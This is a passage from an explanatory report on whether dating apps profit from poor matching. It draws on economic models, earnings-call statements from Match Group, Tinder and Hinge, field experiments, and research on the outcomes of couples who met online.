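| What it can charge | Limited or uniform fees, or advertising, in the main cases with mismatch | One fee, paid only on return visits | Any price for each tier |
| Can partners compensate each other? | No | No, though allowing it gives the same results | Yes |
| What happens to couples | They leave for good | They split up if the fit is poor | They split up at a fixed rate, whatever the fit |
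| Most profitable policy | Delay and some mismatch | Quick introductions, limited information about fit | No mismatch, but perhaps no service for low-ranked users |

Gieselmann's and Wittbrodt's results are compatible, and most likely differ because of how freely the platform can set prices. Like Wittbrodt, Gieselmann finds that assortative matching is the most profitable rule when the platform can charge each type any price. Her mismatches appear when she restricts the fees, introduces advertising, or adds overconfident users. Wittbrodt varies when users pay, but he doesn't cap the price or require everyone to pay the same.

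Whether partners can compensate each other, which economists call transferable utility, probably matters less. An employer can attract a worker with a higher salary, but daters usually can't do anything so direct. Gieselmann gets assortative matching without such payments once fees are free, and Wittbrodt says his model extends easily to markets without them.

Private information about rank doesn't explain the disagreement well either. It normally gives a seller an extra reason to distort what it offers, but Wittbrodt's platform has less information than Gieselmann's and creates no mismatch.

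The disagreement with Antler and colleagues may have a different source. In Wittbrodt's model, good and bad couples are equally likely to split up, so the platform can't win repeat business by pairing people badly. Antler and colleagues also let new users join free, so someone whose first match lasts pays nothing, however good the match is. A joining fee would let the platform charge for the prospect of a good first match, which could weaken their result.

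Dating apps' pricing looks more like that of Gieselmann's restricted platform. They typically sell a few subscription tiers at modest monthly prices or show advertisements, rather than charging thousands of dollars for a quick introduction to a future spouse. This pricing is a reason to take the incentive to delay seriously, but it doesn't show that any company acts on it.

### What competition changes

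All three models assume a monopoly. Gieselmann defends this by pointing out that joining a new platform is worthwhile only if other people join too, and that one company, Match Group, owns many of the most popular dating apps. But users can also find a partner offline, and her model includes this possibility in δ. Delay is less profitable when users are likely to find someone elsewhere in the meantime. If δ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the $10 example, cutting α from 1 to 0.2 raises revenue by only two-thirds, from $500 to $833, instead of more than tripling it.

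Wu and Padmanabhan report that intense competition keeps profit margins low and pushes companies to improve their matching. A monopoly has less reason to do so, because the more it can charge each subscriber, the more it loses when one leaves.

Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2024), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, model this effect of competition directly. They rate each match from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Users never return after a useless match, because they give up on the app, or after a perfect one, because they have no reason to come back. In the main example, the chance that a user returns after a match of quality *u* is *u*(1 − *u*), which is highest at 0.5. A monopoly that wants people to return would therefore like to give everyone a mediocre match.

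They measure the damage with the "price of anarchy", which is the smallest share of the best possible total benefit that users could get under the selfish algorithm. In this example, they prove that users always get at least 18% of the best possible total, however many people use the site. The real loss could be much smaller than this minimum implies.

Abeliuk and colleagues then add competing sites to the model. A user who wants to date again goes back to the same site with probability *u* and otherwise tries a competitor. Users who switch return with a small probability ε each period, so a smaller ε means stronger competition. As ε approaches zero, the selfish site does best by offering perfect matches.

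However, competition has to be very strong to have this effect. According to their formula, a site aims for a match quality of 0.6 when ε is about 0.29, 0.8 when ε is about 0.04, and 0.9 only when ε is about 0.01, which means a user who has switched has about a 1% chance of coming back in any period.

The model also assumes that people use one site at a time. *Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes* (2026) finds that many people use several. This could weaken competition, since a user unhappy with one app may add another and keep both. But it could make delaying a match riskier for an app, because a rival may find the user a partner first. The model doesn't establish which effect is larger.

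Abeliuk and colleagues tested the selfish algorithm on 287 online workers who played a game about mining planets for money. Each planet paid out like a slot machine, with its own average payout. In each of ten rounds, players could stay where they were, ask for a new planet, or leave the game and take six cents for every remaining round. One algorithm assigned planets to maximise the players' total earnings. The selfish algorithm learned which payouts led people to ask for a new planet, and assigned planets to maximise the number of requests.

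In an earlier version of the paper, Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019) report that the selfish algorithm did worse for players than assigning planets at random. Players earned up to twice as much under the algorithm that maximised earnings. Players under the selfish algorithm asked for new planets at least 50% more often, but they were not significantly more likely to quit.

When good planets were scarce, players using the selfish algorithm earned, on average, exactly what they would have earned by leaving at the start. The algorithm had been given no information about that option, but it learned from players' choices roughly how little it could give them without driving them away. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because it shows that an algorithm can learn to exploit users without anyone designing it to. But players didn't need a planet to accept them. The experiment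 also had no rival platforms, so it doesn't test whether competition would help.

A platform can also compete by showing its users fewer candidates. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2018) shows that such a platform can charge more than a rival with unlimited choice and still survive. A user with more candidates to choose from also faces more competitors for each of them. People with poor alternatives outside the platform care more about this competition, so they will pay for a platform that restricts choice. A short list of recommendations is therefore not evidence that a company is holding back good partners.

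### Does the argument prove too much?

An essayist quoted in *Examining the Theory That Dating Apps Have Incentives to Perform Poorly* objects that "the logic applies much more broadly", though without saying the theory is wrong. A shoemaker sells more shoes if they wear out quickly, a dentist earns more if fillings fall out, and a lawyer who bills by the hour earns more if cases drag on. Yet most shoes and fillings are fairly good, so if the argument predicts bad products everywhere, it must be leaving something out.

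Part of the answer is that the prediction sometimes comes true. Abeliuk and colleagues cite evidence that textbook publishers bring out new editions to reduce the value of old copies. But this doesn't explain why dating apps should resemble textbooks more than shoes.

One difference is whether a company can charge more for quality. A shoemaker can charge more for boots that last ten years, and the higher price covers the cost of making them durable. In the $50 example, fast matching was the better business as long as the company could charge for it. The argument that platforms gain from longer searches is strongest where prices can't rise with quality, which is why a payment for successful matches looks attractive in theory.

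Reputation also gives companies a reason to make good matches. The piece that quotes the essayist argues that apps need successful matches to attract more users. Gieselmann's model leaves this out because it fixes the number of people who arrive each period.

Her formula shows how strong the effect would have to be. In the $10 example, a company that matched everyone immediately would need 357 arrivals a month instead of 100 to earn as much as one with α = 0.2. That seems a lot to expect from word of mouth. A smaller improvement, from α = 0.2 to α = 0.3, would pay for itself if it brought in 32% more newcomers, which is more plausible, especially for a young app that few people have heard of. A company that already attracts most single people in a city has fewer newcomers left to attract.

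Network effects make it harder for users to punish a bad dating app by leaving, because they may find few people on a better but smaller one. A new app, however, needs happy users to grow, so its incentives may be good while it is small and get worse once people feel they have to use it.

The most important difference may be that users can't easily judge the quality of the matching. A shoe that falls apart after a month is plainly a bad shoe, but a person who is still single after five months might have a bad app, bad luck or unrealistic standards. Suppose one app gives active users a 20% chance of a match each month and another gives them 30%. After five months, about 33% of people on the first app would still be single, compared with 17% on the second. Either company could calculate its own rate from the records of thousands of users. An individual user has only her own five months to go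 on, and she can learn little from a friend's happy marriage about how many other people the app has failed.

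## What dating apps measure and optimise

Dating companies have records that individual users lack, but until recently Tinder's staff had no shared measure of whether the app was working for its users. Spencer Rascoff became chief executive of Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, in February 2025. According to Umoh, he asked employees what success looked like and got blank stares. Those who did answer often named the quarterly profit targets the company had promised Wall Street, and even designers and software engineers thought in these terms.

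This is Rascoff's own account, and new chief executives have a reason to criticise what they inherited. But it is consistent with the company's results for the end of 2025, which list adjusted EBITDA (roughly, profit before interest, tax and some other costs) and free cash flow among the main measures on which it bases its budget and its managers' pay (Match Group, 2026).

### From profit targets to Sparks

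Rascoff introduced a measure called a Spark. He told investors that it means at least six messages in total between two users, according to AlphaStreet's *Match Group, inc (MTCH) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Three messages from each person would be enough, a lower threshold than the six back-and-forth exchanges in Umoh's description. Tinder reports the number of users who have such a conversation and "Sparks Coverage", the percentage of its users who have one in a given period.

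Tinder counts a conversation as a Spark once it reaches six messages. It chose that threshold after analysing millions of messages, and conversations that reached it were more likely to turn into flirting and plans to meet. A Spark is more informative than a mutual like, since about half of the first messages on one mobile app went unanswered.

A Spark is still far from a relationship. Keen people write more messages and are also more likely to meet, so the link Tinder found between Sparks and dates doesn't show that getting lukewarm people to write six messages would produce more dates. In a test, a Hinge AI feature that suggests opening lines raised the number of likes sent with a comment by about 10%. A similar feature could raise Sparks on Tinder while the number of dates stayed the same. To find out, Tinder would have to check whether the share of Sparks that lead to a date falls when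 its staff try to increase the number of Sparks.

The way Tinder counts Sparks also gives more weight to users who keep searching. Suppose one user meets her future husband in January and deletes the app, while another has a promising chat every month but never finds a relationship. Over the year, the monthly figures count the first user once and the second twelve times.

Match Group presents Sparks to investors mainly as a route to revenue. In February 2026, Rascoff said the company's data indicated that "sparks drive retention", which steadies the number of monthly users and eventually supports revenue (AlphaStreet, *Match Group, inc (MTCH) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In August, he said a better experience brings people back, whether to continue a chat a day later or to look for someone else a month later (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Users who return to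 look for someone else have presumably not formed a lasting relationship with their previous match.

### The Australian tests

In Project Aurora, a large test in Australia, Tinder introduced many changes at once, including a new recommendation system, video checks that users match their photos, and extra marketing. The table compares Tinder's results there with its results worldwide, using figures from its calls with investors. Each figure is the change from a year earlier.

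| | Users with a Spark | Sparks Coverage | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, December 2024 | −11% | −1% | not stated |
| World, December 2025 | −5% | +4% | −9% (whole quarter) |
| World, April to June 2026 | −4% | +2% | −7% |
| Australia, December 2024 | −14% | −2% | −12% (January 2025) |
| Australia, December 2025 | about −8% | +2% | −9% |

Rascoff called Aurora an important "learning engine" and said the results gave him confidence in the turnaround. But Australia did no better than the rest of the world. The annual fall in Sparks slowed by about six percentage points in both, and coverage improved by four points in Australia and five worldwide. Tinder had also introduced some of the same changes in other countries, which may explain why Australia didn't stand out. Aurora had no untreated comparison group, so it provides little evidence about whether any of the changes worked or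 which ones did.

The rise in coverage is also less encouraging than it looks, because it happened only because total users fell faster than the number of people having these conversations. In late 2025, monthly users were down 9% and Sparks were down 5%, which accounts for the 4% rise in coverage (0.95 / 0.91 ≈ 1.04).

A rise in coverage could mean that the remaining users are better served, or just that people who weren't getting conversations have left. If 40 of 100 users have a Spark and ten of the others quit, coverage rises from 40% to 44% although nobody is better off. Rascoff told analysts that something like this does happen. He said the new recommendations improve women's experience but can draw their attention away from certain men, who then visit less. "That's okay", he said. It may well be okay for the women, but the metric doesn't record whether those men found someone elsewhere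 or gave up.

### What better matches cost Tinder

In November 2025, Rascoff told an analyst that changes to Tinder's recommendations that help users usually come "at some revenue hit". He said Tinder runs dozens and sometimes hundreds of recommendation algorithms at the same time, and that one of them had raised women's matches by 4% and improved both Sparks and retention without reducing revenue. He called this result "really uncommon".

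This is probably the best public evidence that the conflict in the economic models exists inside a real company. Rascoff was describing what Tinder's tests usually find, and the finding doesn't flatter the business. (It does give investors a comforting explanation for weak revenue, so it isn't entirely against his interest.)

But the tests don't show that revenue falls because happy couples leave, as it does in the models. Some of the changes Rascoff expected to be costly give away part of what Tinder sells, for example by letting people who don't pay see a few of the users who have already liked them. Others may drive away paying customers who were getting little attention. The tests also measure revenue over a short period, and Rascoff argues that better results will pay for themselves later through word of mouth.

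So far the tests have cost less than the company expected. It forecast that they would reduce Tinder's revenue by $14 million in the last quarter of 2025, but they reduced it by $6 million, a little over 1% of the total. For 2026 it first expected to lose $60 million, then lowered the estimate in August to between $30 million and $40 million, according to *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*. The costs may be lower because helping users is cheaper than managers feared, or because managers have avoided the most expensive ways of doing it.

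The promised growth has not arrived yet. Match Group's revenue rose 4% in the first quarter of 2026, and new registrations at Tinder rose for the first time in two years (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Why an anxious AI romantic now drives Match Group’s dating apps*). Revenue then fell 1% in the second quarter. In the third, it fell 2.5% to $891.2 million, and the number of paying users fell 5% to 13.8 million (FinancialContent, 2026, *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results*).

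Tinder's usage figures are more encouraging. Rascoff told Umoh that matches were up 14% from a year earlier, and said in August that a new version of the algorithm had moved Sparks "substantially higher" in the second half of July. He expects Tinder to grow again in 2027. A reputation for good matches takes time to build, so these results neither refute his argument nor yet support it.

### Hinge asks about dates

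Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", and Match Group describes its single objective as getting users out on great dates. To try to measure this, Hinge introduced a survey called We Met in 2018. It asks users who have exchanged phone numbers whether they went on a date, and whether their match was the type of person they would like to see again. Hinge said it would use the answers to improve its recommendations.

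This is a much better label than a Spark because it records something that happened away from the app and can distinguish a good date from a bad one. The two people can also give different answers, which matters because both have to want a second date. Its main weakness is that some people won't answer. A couple who delete the app after a wonderful first date may never see the question, and someone who gives up on dating after a terrible one may not see it either. Even a complete set of answers would only describe the first few days or weeks.

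In 2018 Hinge launched Most Compatible, a feature that recommends one person a day and, according to the company, uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm. In the textbook version, the members of two groups rank each other, and everyone in one group proposes to their first choice. Those in the other group provisionally keep the best proposal they have received and reject the rest, and anyone rejected proposes to their next choice. This continues until nobody has a proposal left to make. Hinge's users don't submit ranked lists, so the app has to infer their rankings from whom they like and whom they pass over.

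The result is called "stable" because no two people would both rather be with each other than with the partners the algorithm gave them. This doesn't imply that the couples will last. Hinge's matches are stable in this sense only to the extent that its inferred rankings are right, and users can ignore its suggestions.

Hinge said that users were eight times more likely to go on a date with their Most Compatible recommendation than with other people the app showed them. Almost any sensible algorithm's top pick should lead to dates much more often than its average pick, so a fairer test would compare the top picks of two algorithms.

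Hinge's finances are some evidence that people will pay more for better matching. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 22% while Tinder's shrank slightly. Each paying user brought in about $33 a month, compared with about $18 at Tinder. But users may be paying for the promise of a relationship rather than a higher chance of one, and Hinge attracts people who are already more serious about dating.

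Hinge also has a recent feature that lets people who deleted their accounts return without re-entering their details. This is convenient for someone whose relationship has ended, but it means that a deleted account is a poor measure of success. It also means that Hinge, like the platform in Antler and colleagues' model, can earn money from couples who break up.

Less is known about Bumble's objectives. Its founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, returned as chief executive in 2025 and said the company would put the quality of its members ahead of their number, even if it lost paying users. This describes who should be on the app but not how the app ranks them. Marketplace reports that Bumble is leaving the stock market after an investment firm bought it, so outsiders will probably learn less about it in future.

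### What researchers found in platforms' data

All the figures so far are self-reported by companies. A few academics have worked directly with dating platforms' data, and their results suggest that what earns money and what produces matches overlap more than a cynic would expect.

In *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, Celdir, Cho and Hwang (2024) studied data on more than 240,000 users of a large platform in Asia. They found that its algorithm was more likely to recommend people whom other users rated highly, which is called popularity bias. In their simulations, giving all users equal exposure, which seems fairer, reduced both the platform's revenue and the number of matches. Popular users attract likes and keep people interested, which leads to matches as long as the popular users still accept some of the people who like them.

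A platform that shows popular people too often isn't necessarily giving up matches to make money, although the simulations counted matches on the platform rather than lasting couples.

Rios, Saban and Zheng (2023) tested a new algorithm with a large US dating company in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*. The algorithm chose which profiles to show by taking into account likes that might be returned days later. In the company's data, people who had recently got more matches became less likely to like anyone new, and the algorithm accounted for this too. In a field experiment, it produced at least 27% more matches than the company's own algorithm.

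A hard problem that the company's engineers hadn't solved explains this more simply than a decision to hold matches back. A company that profited from bad matching would also have had little reason to invite researchers to improve it.

Features that users value can also lead to worse results for them. In *One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating*, Bapna, Ramaprasad and colleagues (2016) let a random half of 100,000 new users of a North American dating site view profiles without leaving a trace, which sites often sell as a premium feature. These users viewed more profiles but got fewer matches, and their matches were no better.

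This seems to be because a visible profile visit is a mild signal of interest, which the other person can follow up. The effect was strongest for women, who tended not to send the first message and so relied more on being noticed. A site that judged this feature by profile views would have considered it a success, and one that judged it by sales might have too. The experiment provides no evidence that the site knew the feature it was selling reduced its customers' chances.

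### Whether any app holds back good matches

None of this evidence shows a dating app deliberately hiding people it expects a user to get on with. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't see how the apps rank people and a company that did this would be unlikely to disclose it. Users have sued Match Group over design features they consider addictive, but the complaint is only an allegation.

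Apps openly charge for access to promising matches. Tinder charges users to see who has already liked them. The app already has these people's consent, which is the hardest thing for an algorithm to predict. Hinge puts the people it expects a user to find especially appealing in a section called Standouts, and the user can contact them only by sending a "Rose". Everyone gets one free Rose a week and can buy more. Both features can delay matches for people who don't pay, but users know about the features, whereas they wouldn't know if an app secretly moved good matches down the list.

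A company could also hold back good matches without anyone deciding to. Suppose it tries a hundred ranking rules and keeps the one that earns the most over the next month. If Rascoff is right that better recommendations usually reduce revenue, this process will tend to reject the rules that produce them, and the engineers may never learn why the winning rule was profitable. In Abeliuk and colleagues' planet game, an algorithm similarly learned to give players barely enough to stay.

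Tinder's own test records would be the best evidence on this question. They should show how many algorithms improved users' results, how much revenue each one cost, and which ones Tinder decided not to launch.

### AI matchmakers

Several companies now offer a few suggestions chosen by AI instead of an endless list of profiles. The biggest experiment is probably Tinder's Chemistry, which asks users questions and, if they agree, looks through the photos on their phones for clues to their interests and personality. It shows them a few people a day. Tinder was running Chemistry in Australia and New Zealand by November 2025, and Rascoff said it leads to more compatible matches and more engaging conversations. The Aurora figures can't confirm this, because Chemistry was only one of many changes in Australia.

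Rascoff listed building Chemistry into Tinder's main app among the changes that might reduce revenue. By contrast, Grindr, an app for gay men and other LGBTQ people, charges $120 a month for Edge, an AI service that assesses how compatible two profiles are and recommends dates. Marketplace puts the usual price of app add-ons at $15 to $50.

In Gieselmann's model, platforms delay matches partly because they can't charge enough for a quick one. A higher price weakens that reason, but Edge still charges by the month, so a subscriber who finds a partner in the first week pays $120 and one who searches for a year pays $1,440.

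Start-ups have tried other ways of matching and charging users. Ditto, which is aimed at college students, skips browsing and texts two people a plan for a date. Known interviews its users by voice and has experimented with charging per date rather than per month. Charging per date gives the company a reason to get users on dates quickly, but it also earns twenty times as much from a customer who goes on twenty bad dates as from one who goes on a single good one. Justin McLeod, the founder of Hinge, left to start Overtone, which uses AI and voice tools and is backed by Match Group.

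These services are too new for anyone to know how their couples will be doing in five years. At best, their early figures can show that people went on more dates or liked them more. The early customers of an AI matchmaker may also be unusually serious about finding a partner, so without a comparison group, even a high rate of second dates would be weak evidence that the matching works.

Rascoff told Edgecliffe-Johnson that he thinks people will probably leave shopping decisions entirely to AI, but he doesn't expect them to do the same when choosing a partner. His staff already consult AI about what users want, using "Abby the anxious romantic", a chatbot loaded with interviews and research on young women. They can use it to find out immediately how a 19-year-old might feel about a new feature, but not whether she would be glad of it ten years later.

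Hinge is building a system that will learn when a user needs help and which prompt to offer, such as a tip or a nudge. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. The system will learn to get people to write to each other if the reward is a reply, while rewarding good answers to the We Met survey could lead it to stop the chat early and suggest that they meet.

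## What happens to couples who meet online

Dating companies usually have no data on couples after they stop using the app, so most evidence on how these couples fare comes from surveys of the general population. These surveys can reach many such couples because meeting online has become common. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) reports that the share of US heterosexual couples who met online quadrupled from the early 2000s and passed 40% by 2021. The figure comes from How Couples Meet and Stay Together, a survey project led by the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld.

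Researchers disagree about whether couples who meet online do slightly better or slightly worse than others. Either way, the differences they find are small.

### Surveys of couples

The best-known result in favour of meeting online comes from a survey that the psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues published in 2013. It covered 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012, more than a third of whom had met their spouse online. Wickelgren's *Online Dating May Lead to Better Marriages* reports that 5.96% of the marriages that began online had already broken up, compared with 7.67% of the others, a difference of less than two percentage points. People who had met online also scored slightly higher on marital satisfaction, at 5.64 against 5.48.

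The dating site eHarmony paid for the survey. Cacioppo was a paid adviser to the company, and one of his co-authors had been a director of its research laboratory, according to the University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages*. eHarmony agreed in advance to let the researchers publish whatever they found, and two independent statisticians checked the analysis. These safeguards make it unlikely that anyone distorted the numbers. But they don't address a harder problem. Cacioppo acknowledged that people who met their spouse online may have had different personalities or been keener to marry for life.

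A more recent and much broader survey found the opposite. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, studied 6,646 partnered people across 50 countries. About 16% had met their partner online, with the share ranging from 7% in Ghana to 33% in Poland. The main comparison covers only relationships that began in 2010 or later.

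People answered one question about how the couple had met, choosing either "online" or "in a traditional way". They also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 in a single question and answered fifteen questions about love, five each on intimacy, passion and commitment. The averages below are adjusted for gender, age, social status and relationship length.

| | Met offline | Met online | Coefficient for meeting online |
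|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.28 | 4.20 | −0.091 |
| Intimacy | 4.26 | 4.20 | −0.080 |
| Passion | 4.04 | 3.96 | −0.087 |
| Commitment | 4.31 | 4.23 | −0.097 |

The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations, which would make each gap about a tenth of the typical spread between people. All four gaps are statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for satisfaction runs from −0.162 to −0.020, so the true gap could be very close to zero.

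Kowal and colleagues also report much larger effect sizes, between 0.35 and 0.51 standard deviations, which are hard to reconcile with these averages. For satisfaction, a gap of 0.08 points and an effect size of 0.43 would imply a standard deviation of 0.19. But when people answer in whole numbers and the averages are 4.20 and 4.28, the standard deviation can't be below about 0.4, even if everyone answers 4 or 5. The effect size for satisfaction should therefore be about 0.2 at most, and the coefficient of 0.09 is more believable.

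The survey also missed couples who had already separated. Suppose 100 couples meet online and 100 meet offline, and half of each group are happy. Before the survey, 20 of the unhappy online couples and 40 of the unhappy offline couples split up. Researchers would then find that 50 of the 80 remaining online couples were happy (63%), compared with 50 of the 60 remaining offline couples (83%), although the two groups started out equally happy.

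Kowal and colleagues tried to correct for this with propensity score matching. They estimated each person's chance of having met their partner online from age, gender, social status and relationship length, then reweighted the sample so that the online and offline groups had similar estimated chances. The gap remained, which makes it less likely that those four characteristics explain it. However, reweighting can't correct for the absence of couples who had split up before the survey.

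Potarca (2020), in *The demography of swiping right*, used a 2018 Swiss government survey to study dating apps and dating websites separately. Her sample included 3,245 people who had met their partner in the previous ten years, only 104 of them through an app and 264 through a website. On a scale from 0 to 10, the app group was 0.17 points less satisfied than people who had met offline, and the website group was 0.19 points more satisfied. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

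These results are compatible with those of Kowal and colleagues. A gap of 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to 0.2 on Potarca's scale, which is close to her estimate for apps. With only 104 people in the app group, her margin of error was more than 0.4 points either way, so she could easily have missed a gap of this size.

Her study is more useful on whether couples who met through an app avoid commitment. Among people who lived apart from their partner, those who had met through an app had nearly four times the odds of planning to move in together within two years as those who had met offline. Women who had met their partner through an app were also more likely to plan a child within three years. These are only intentions, but they are the opposite of what critics of swiping would expect.

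Following the same couples over time is a better way to study break-ups. Rosenfeld did this with couples he first surveyed in 2009. In *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet* (2017), he reported that couples who had met online were no more likely to break up than those who had met offline, and that among heterosexual couples, those who had met online married sooner. But all the couples he followed had met before Tinder existed.

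Some of the gap may have more to do with a couple's friends and family than with the match itself. One survey of married people, described by PsyPost (2023), asked whether society looked down on how the couple had met and whether friends and family supported the relationship. PsyPost also describes a study in which couples who had met through online dating did worse only if they didn't talk about their relationship on social media. Posting may win a couple support from friends, or happy couples may post more.

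### Why these surveys can't judge an algorithm

Many couples who "met online" did not meet through a matching algorithm. In Cacioppo's survey, only about 45% of those who met online did so through a dating site. Others met through social networks, instant messages, multiplayer games or virtual worlds. Kowal and colleagues similarly use a single category for couples matched by eHarmony and couples who started talking in the comments on a social media photo.

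The services have also changed. eHarmony used to ask new members 258 questions before suggesting anyone, while early Tinder users judged each other mostly by photos. The older survey may have found better results because the older services matched people better, but their users were different too. People who had met online tended to have higher incomes in Cacioppo's survey, but lower social status in the survey by Kowal and colleagues. Both teams adjusted for differences like these, but the users had probably also changed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

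Some people also have few chances to meet a partner offline. Rosenfeld and his colleague Reuben Thomas found in 2012 that gay, lesbian and middle-aged people were especially likely to meet partners online. Without an app, a lesbian in a small town may not find a partner at all. Comparing her relationship with those of people who met through friends would leave out most of the app's benefit to her.

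The surveys of couples also exclude everyone who used an app and never found a partner. Suppose one app has 1,000 users and produces 20 couples with an average satisfaction of 4.5, while another of the same size produces 300 couples with an average of 4.2. The first app would score higher in a survey of couples, although it left 960 users single and the second left 400.

### Marriages and divorces across whole counties

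Counting every marriage and divorce in an area avoids part of this problem, because the totals also reflect people who used the apps without success and couples who met elsewhere. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) did this for well over a thousand US counties in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, which covers desktop dating sites from 2002 to 2013 and mobile apps from 2017 to 2023.

A county with many single people will have a lot of online dating and few weddings even if online dating has no effect on marriage. Ershov and colleagues therefore used online dating activity in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away to predict each county's own activity, and studied only the predicted part. If more people nearby join an app, local people have more profiles to look at and so more reason to join. The method works only if whatever made the neighbours join has no other effect on local marriages.

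In the desktop era, a 1% increase in online dating led to 0.50% more divorces the following year and no clear change in marriages. In the app era, the same increase led to 0.40% fewer marriages and 0.33% fewer divorces.

These effects seem too large. If they were accurate, a county where app use rose by half would have about 15% fewer weddings a year later. Ershov and colleagues warn that activity in nearby counties is a weak predictor by one standard test, which can make this method unreliable. When they compared usage with marriages and divorces directly, they found no significant relationship. A change across a whole region, such as rising rents, could also affect both dating and marriage. They did get broadly similar results with other distances, and found no effect when they replaced nearby counties with random ones.

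Even if the estimates are right, more divorces don't necessarily mean worse relationships. The increase in the desktop era came mainly from use by people over 35, many of whom were presumably already married. A site that showed unhappy spouses they could find someone better might raise the divorce rate and still improve their lives. Surveys like Cacioppo's could miss this effect, because they would count a marriage that began in a bar as a failed offline match even if a dating site had helped to end it. The fall in divorces in the app era is also ambiguous, since fewer marriages eventually mean fewer divorces.

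### Tinder's arrival on campus

The most convincing evidence on the effects of a dating app comes from how Tinder recruited its first users. Its founders promoted it through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at US colleges, and hired members to spread the word. In 2013, a Tinder representative at Tufts University estimated that 80% of fraternity and sorority members there used it, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

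Büyükeren and colleagues used anonymous health surveys of about 1.1 million students from 2008 to 2019. They measured how much club members' answers changed after Tinder took off in the summer of 2013, then subtracted the change among other students. Because they compared students at the same college in the same term, a general shift in campus culture can't explain the results unless it affected club members more. Before 2013, sexual activity in the two groups followed parallel trends.

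| Outcome | Average, all students | Extra change among club members |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 |
| Had sex in the past year | 67.4% | +3.1 points |
| More than eight partners in the past year | 1.7% | +0.6 points |
| In a relationship | 47.3% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Living with a partner | 11.4% | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Abusive relationship in the past year | 10.5% | 0.0 points (not significant) |
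| Sexual assault in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 points |
| Chlamydia in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 points |

Club members had more sexual partners, but they were no more likely to be in a relationship, and those who were didn't report fewer problems. This fits Antler and colleagues' prediction that easier searching makes people try more partners before they settle down. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that many students used Tinder for casual sex.

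Sexual activity also became more unequal. The share of students with more than eight partners rose by about a third of its average level, while the share who had had sex at all rose by only about 5%. The increases were larger for men. An app that helps people meet others outside their social circle seems to help popular people most, which is consistent with the "super stars" researchers see in platforms' data.

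The rise in reported sexual assault is the most serious finding. Greater willingness to report assault could explain it only if that willingness grew more among club members than among their classmates. Büyükeren and colleagues also compared colleges by how many of their students belonged to clubs and found no significant rise in assault, but that comparison was too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one among club members.

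Club members' mental health scores, by contrast, improved by 0.033 standard deviations. The improvement was clearer for women, who also reported fewer problems with eating disorders. Büyükeren and colleagues suggest that romantic attention may have improved students' self-image. The effect is tiny, but it is evidence against the popular claim that dating apps have caused a general decline in young people's mental health.

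The results for lasting relationships may not apply to students outside the clubs. At colleges with more club members, these students became more likely to live with a partner after Tinder arrived. Club members could already meet people at plenty of parties, so Tinder may have added less to their chances of finding a serious partner.

This study is much better than the surveys at separating cause from selection, but it measures the effect of Tinder as a whole. Tinder gave students more people to choose from, let them show interest without risking public rejection, and perhaps changed what they expected from dating. The study can't separate the ranking algorithm's effect from these, or show whether a different algorithm would have produced more lasting couples. Each survey it used also covered different students, so nobody knows how those who used Tinder in 2013 fared after college.

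### How much an algorithm could know about a couple

An algorithm can choose lasting couples only if something about two people predicts, before they meet, how well they will get on. Psychologists test this by splitting one person's liking for another into parts:

liking of *i* for *j* = average + *a* + *p* + *r*

*a* is how much *i* tends to like everyone, *p* is how much everyone tends to like *j*, and *r* is what *i* feels for *j* in particular, which people usually call chemistry or compatibility. Kanoria and Saban's model similarly separates a person's general quality from someone else's private taste for them.

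In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tried to predict all three parts. Single people answered more than 100 sets of questions about their traits and what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute speed dates. The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and can detect complicated interactions between two people's answers. The models predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how much people liked others in general, and 7% to 27% of the variation in how much others liked them. They couldn't predict any of the variation in who particularly liked whom.

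This matters because only *r* can make one way of pairing people better overall than another. Suppose every woman likes Sam two points more than Joe. If a platform introduces Sam to Priya instead of Nina, Priya gains two points and Nina, who now meets Joe, loses two. The total is the same however the platform pairs them. An algorithm that knows only who is popular can still prevent wasted introductions, since it can avoid suggesting people who will say no. But as long as everyone ends up with someone, it can't raise the total by pairing them differently. (Some economic models get round this by assuming that two high-ranked people gain extra from being together, which amounts to assuming a predictable *r*.)

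The experiment involved only a few hundred people, so it may have missed patterns that would show up in a few million. It also relied on questionnaires, while apps can learn from whom people actually like. CoupLink's model for returned likes scored 0.800, far better than chance. However, a model could get much of that score by learning who is popular and who is picky, so the score alone doesn't show that the model can predict compatibility.

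Four minutes may also be too short for compatibility to show. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, tracked 208 single people's interest in 1,065 potential partners over seven months. They found only modest support for the idea that certain types of people are drawn to certain other types. People were also no more interested in partners who matched the ideals they had described beforehand. This weakens the case for services that ask users to list what they want and then look for it.

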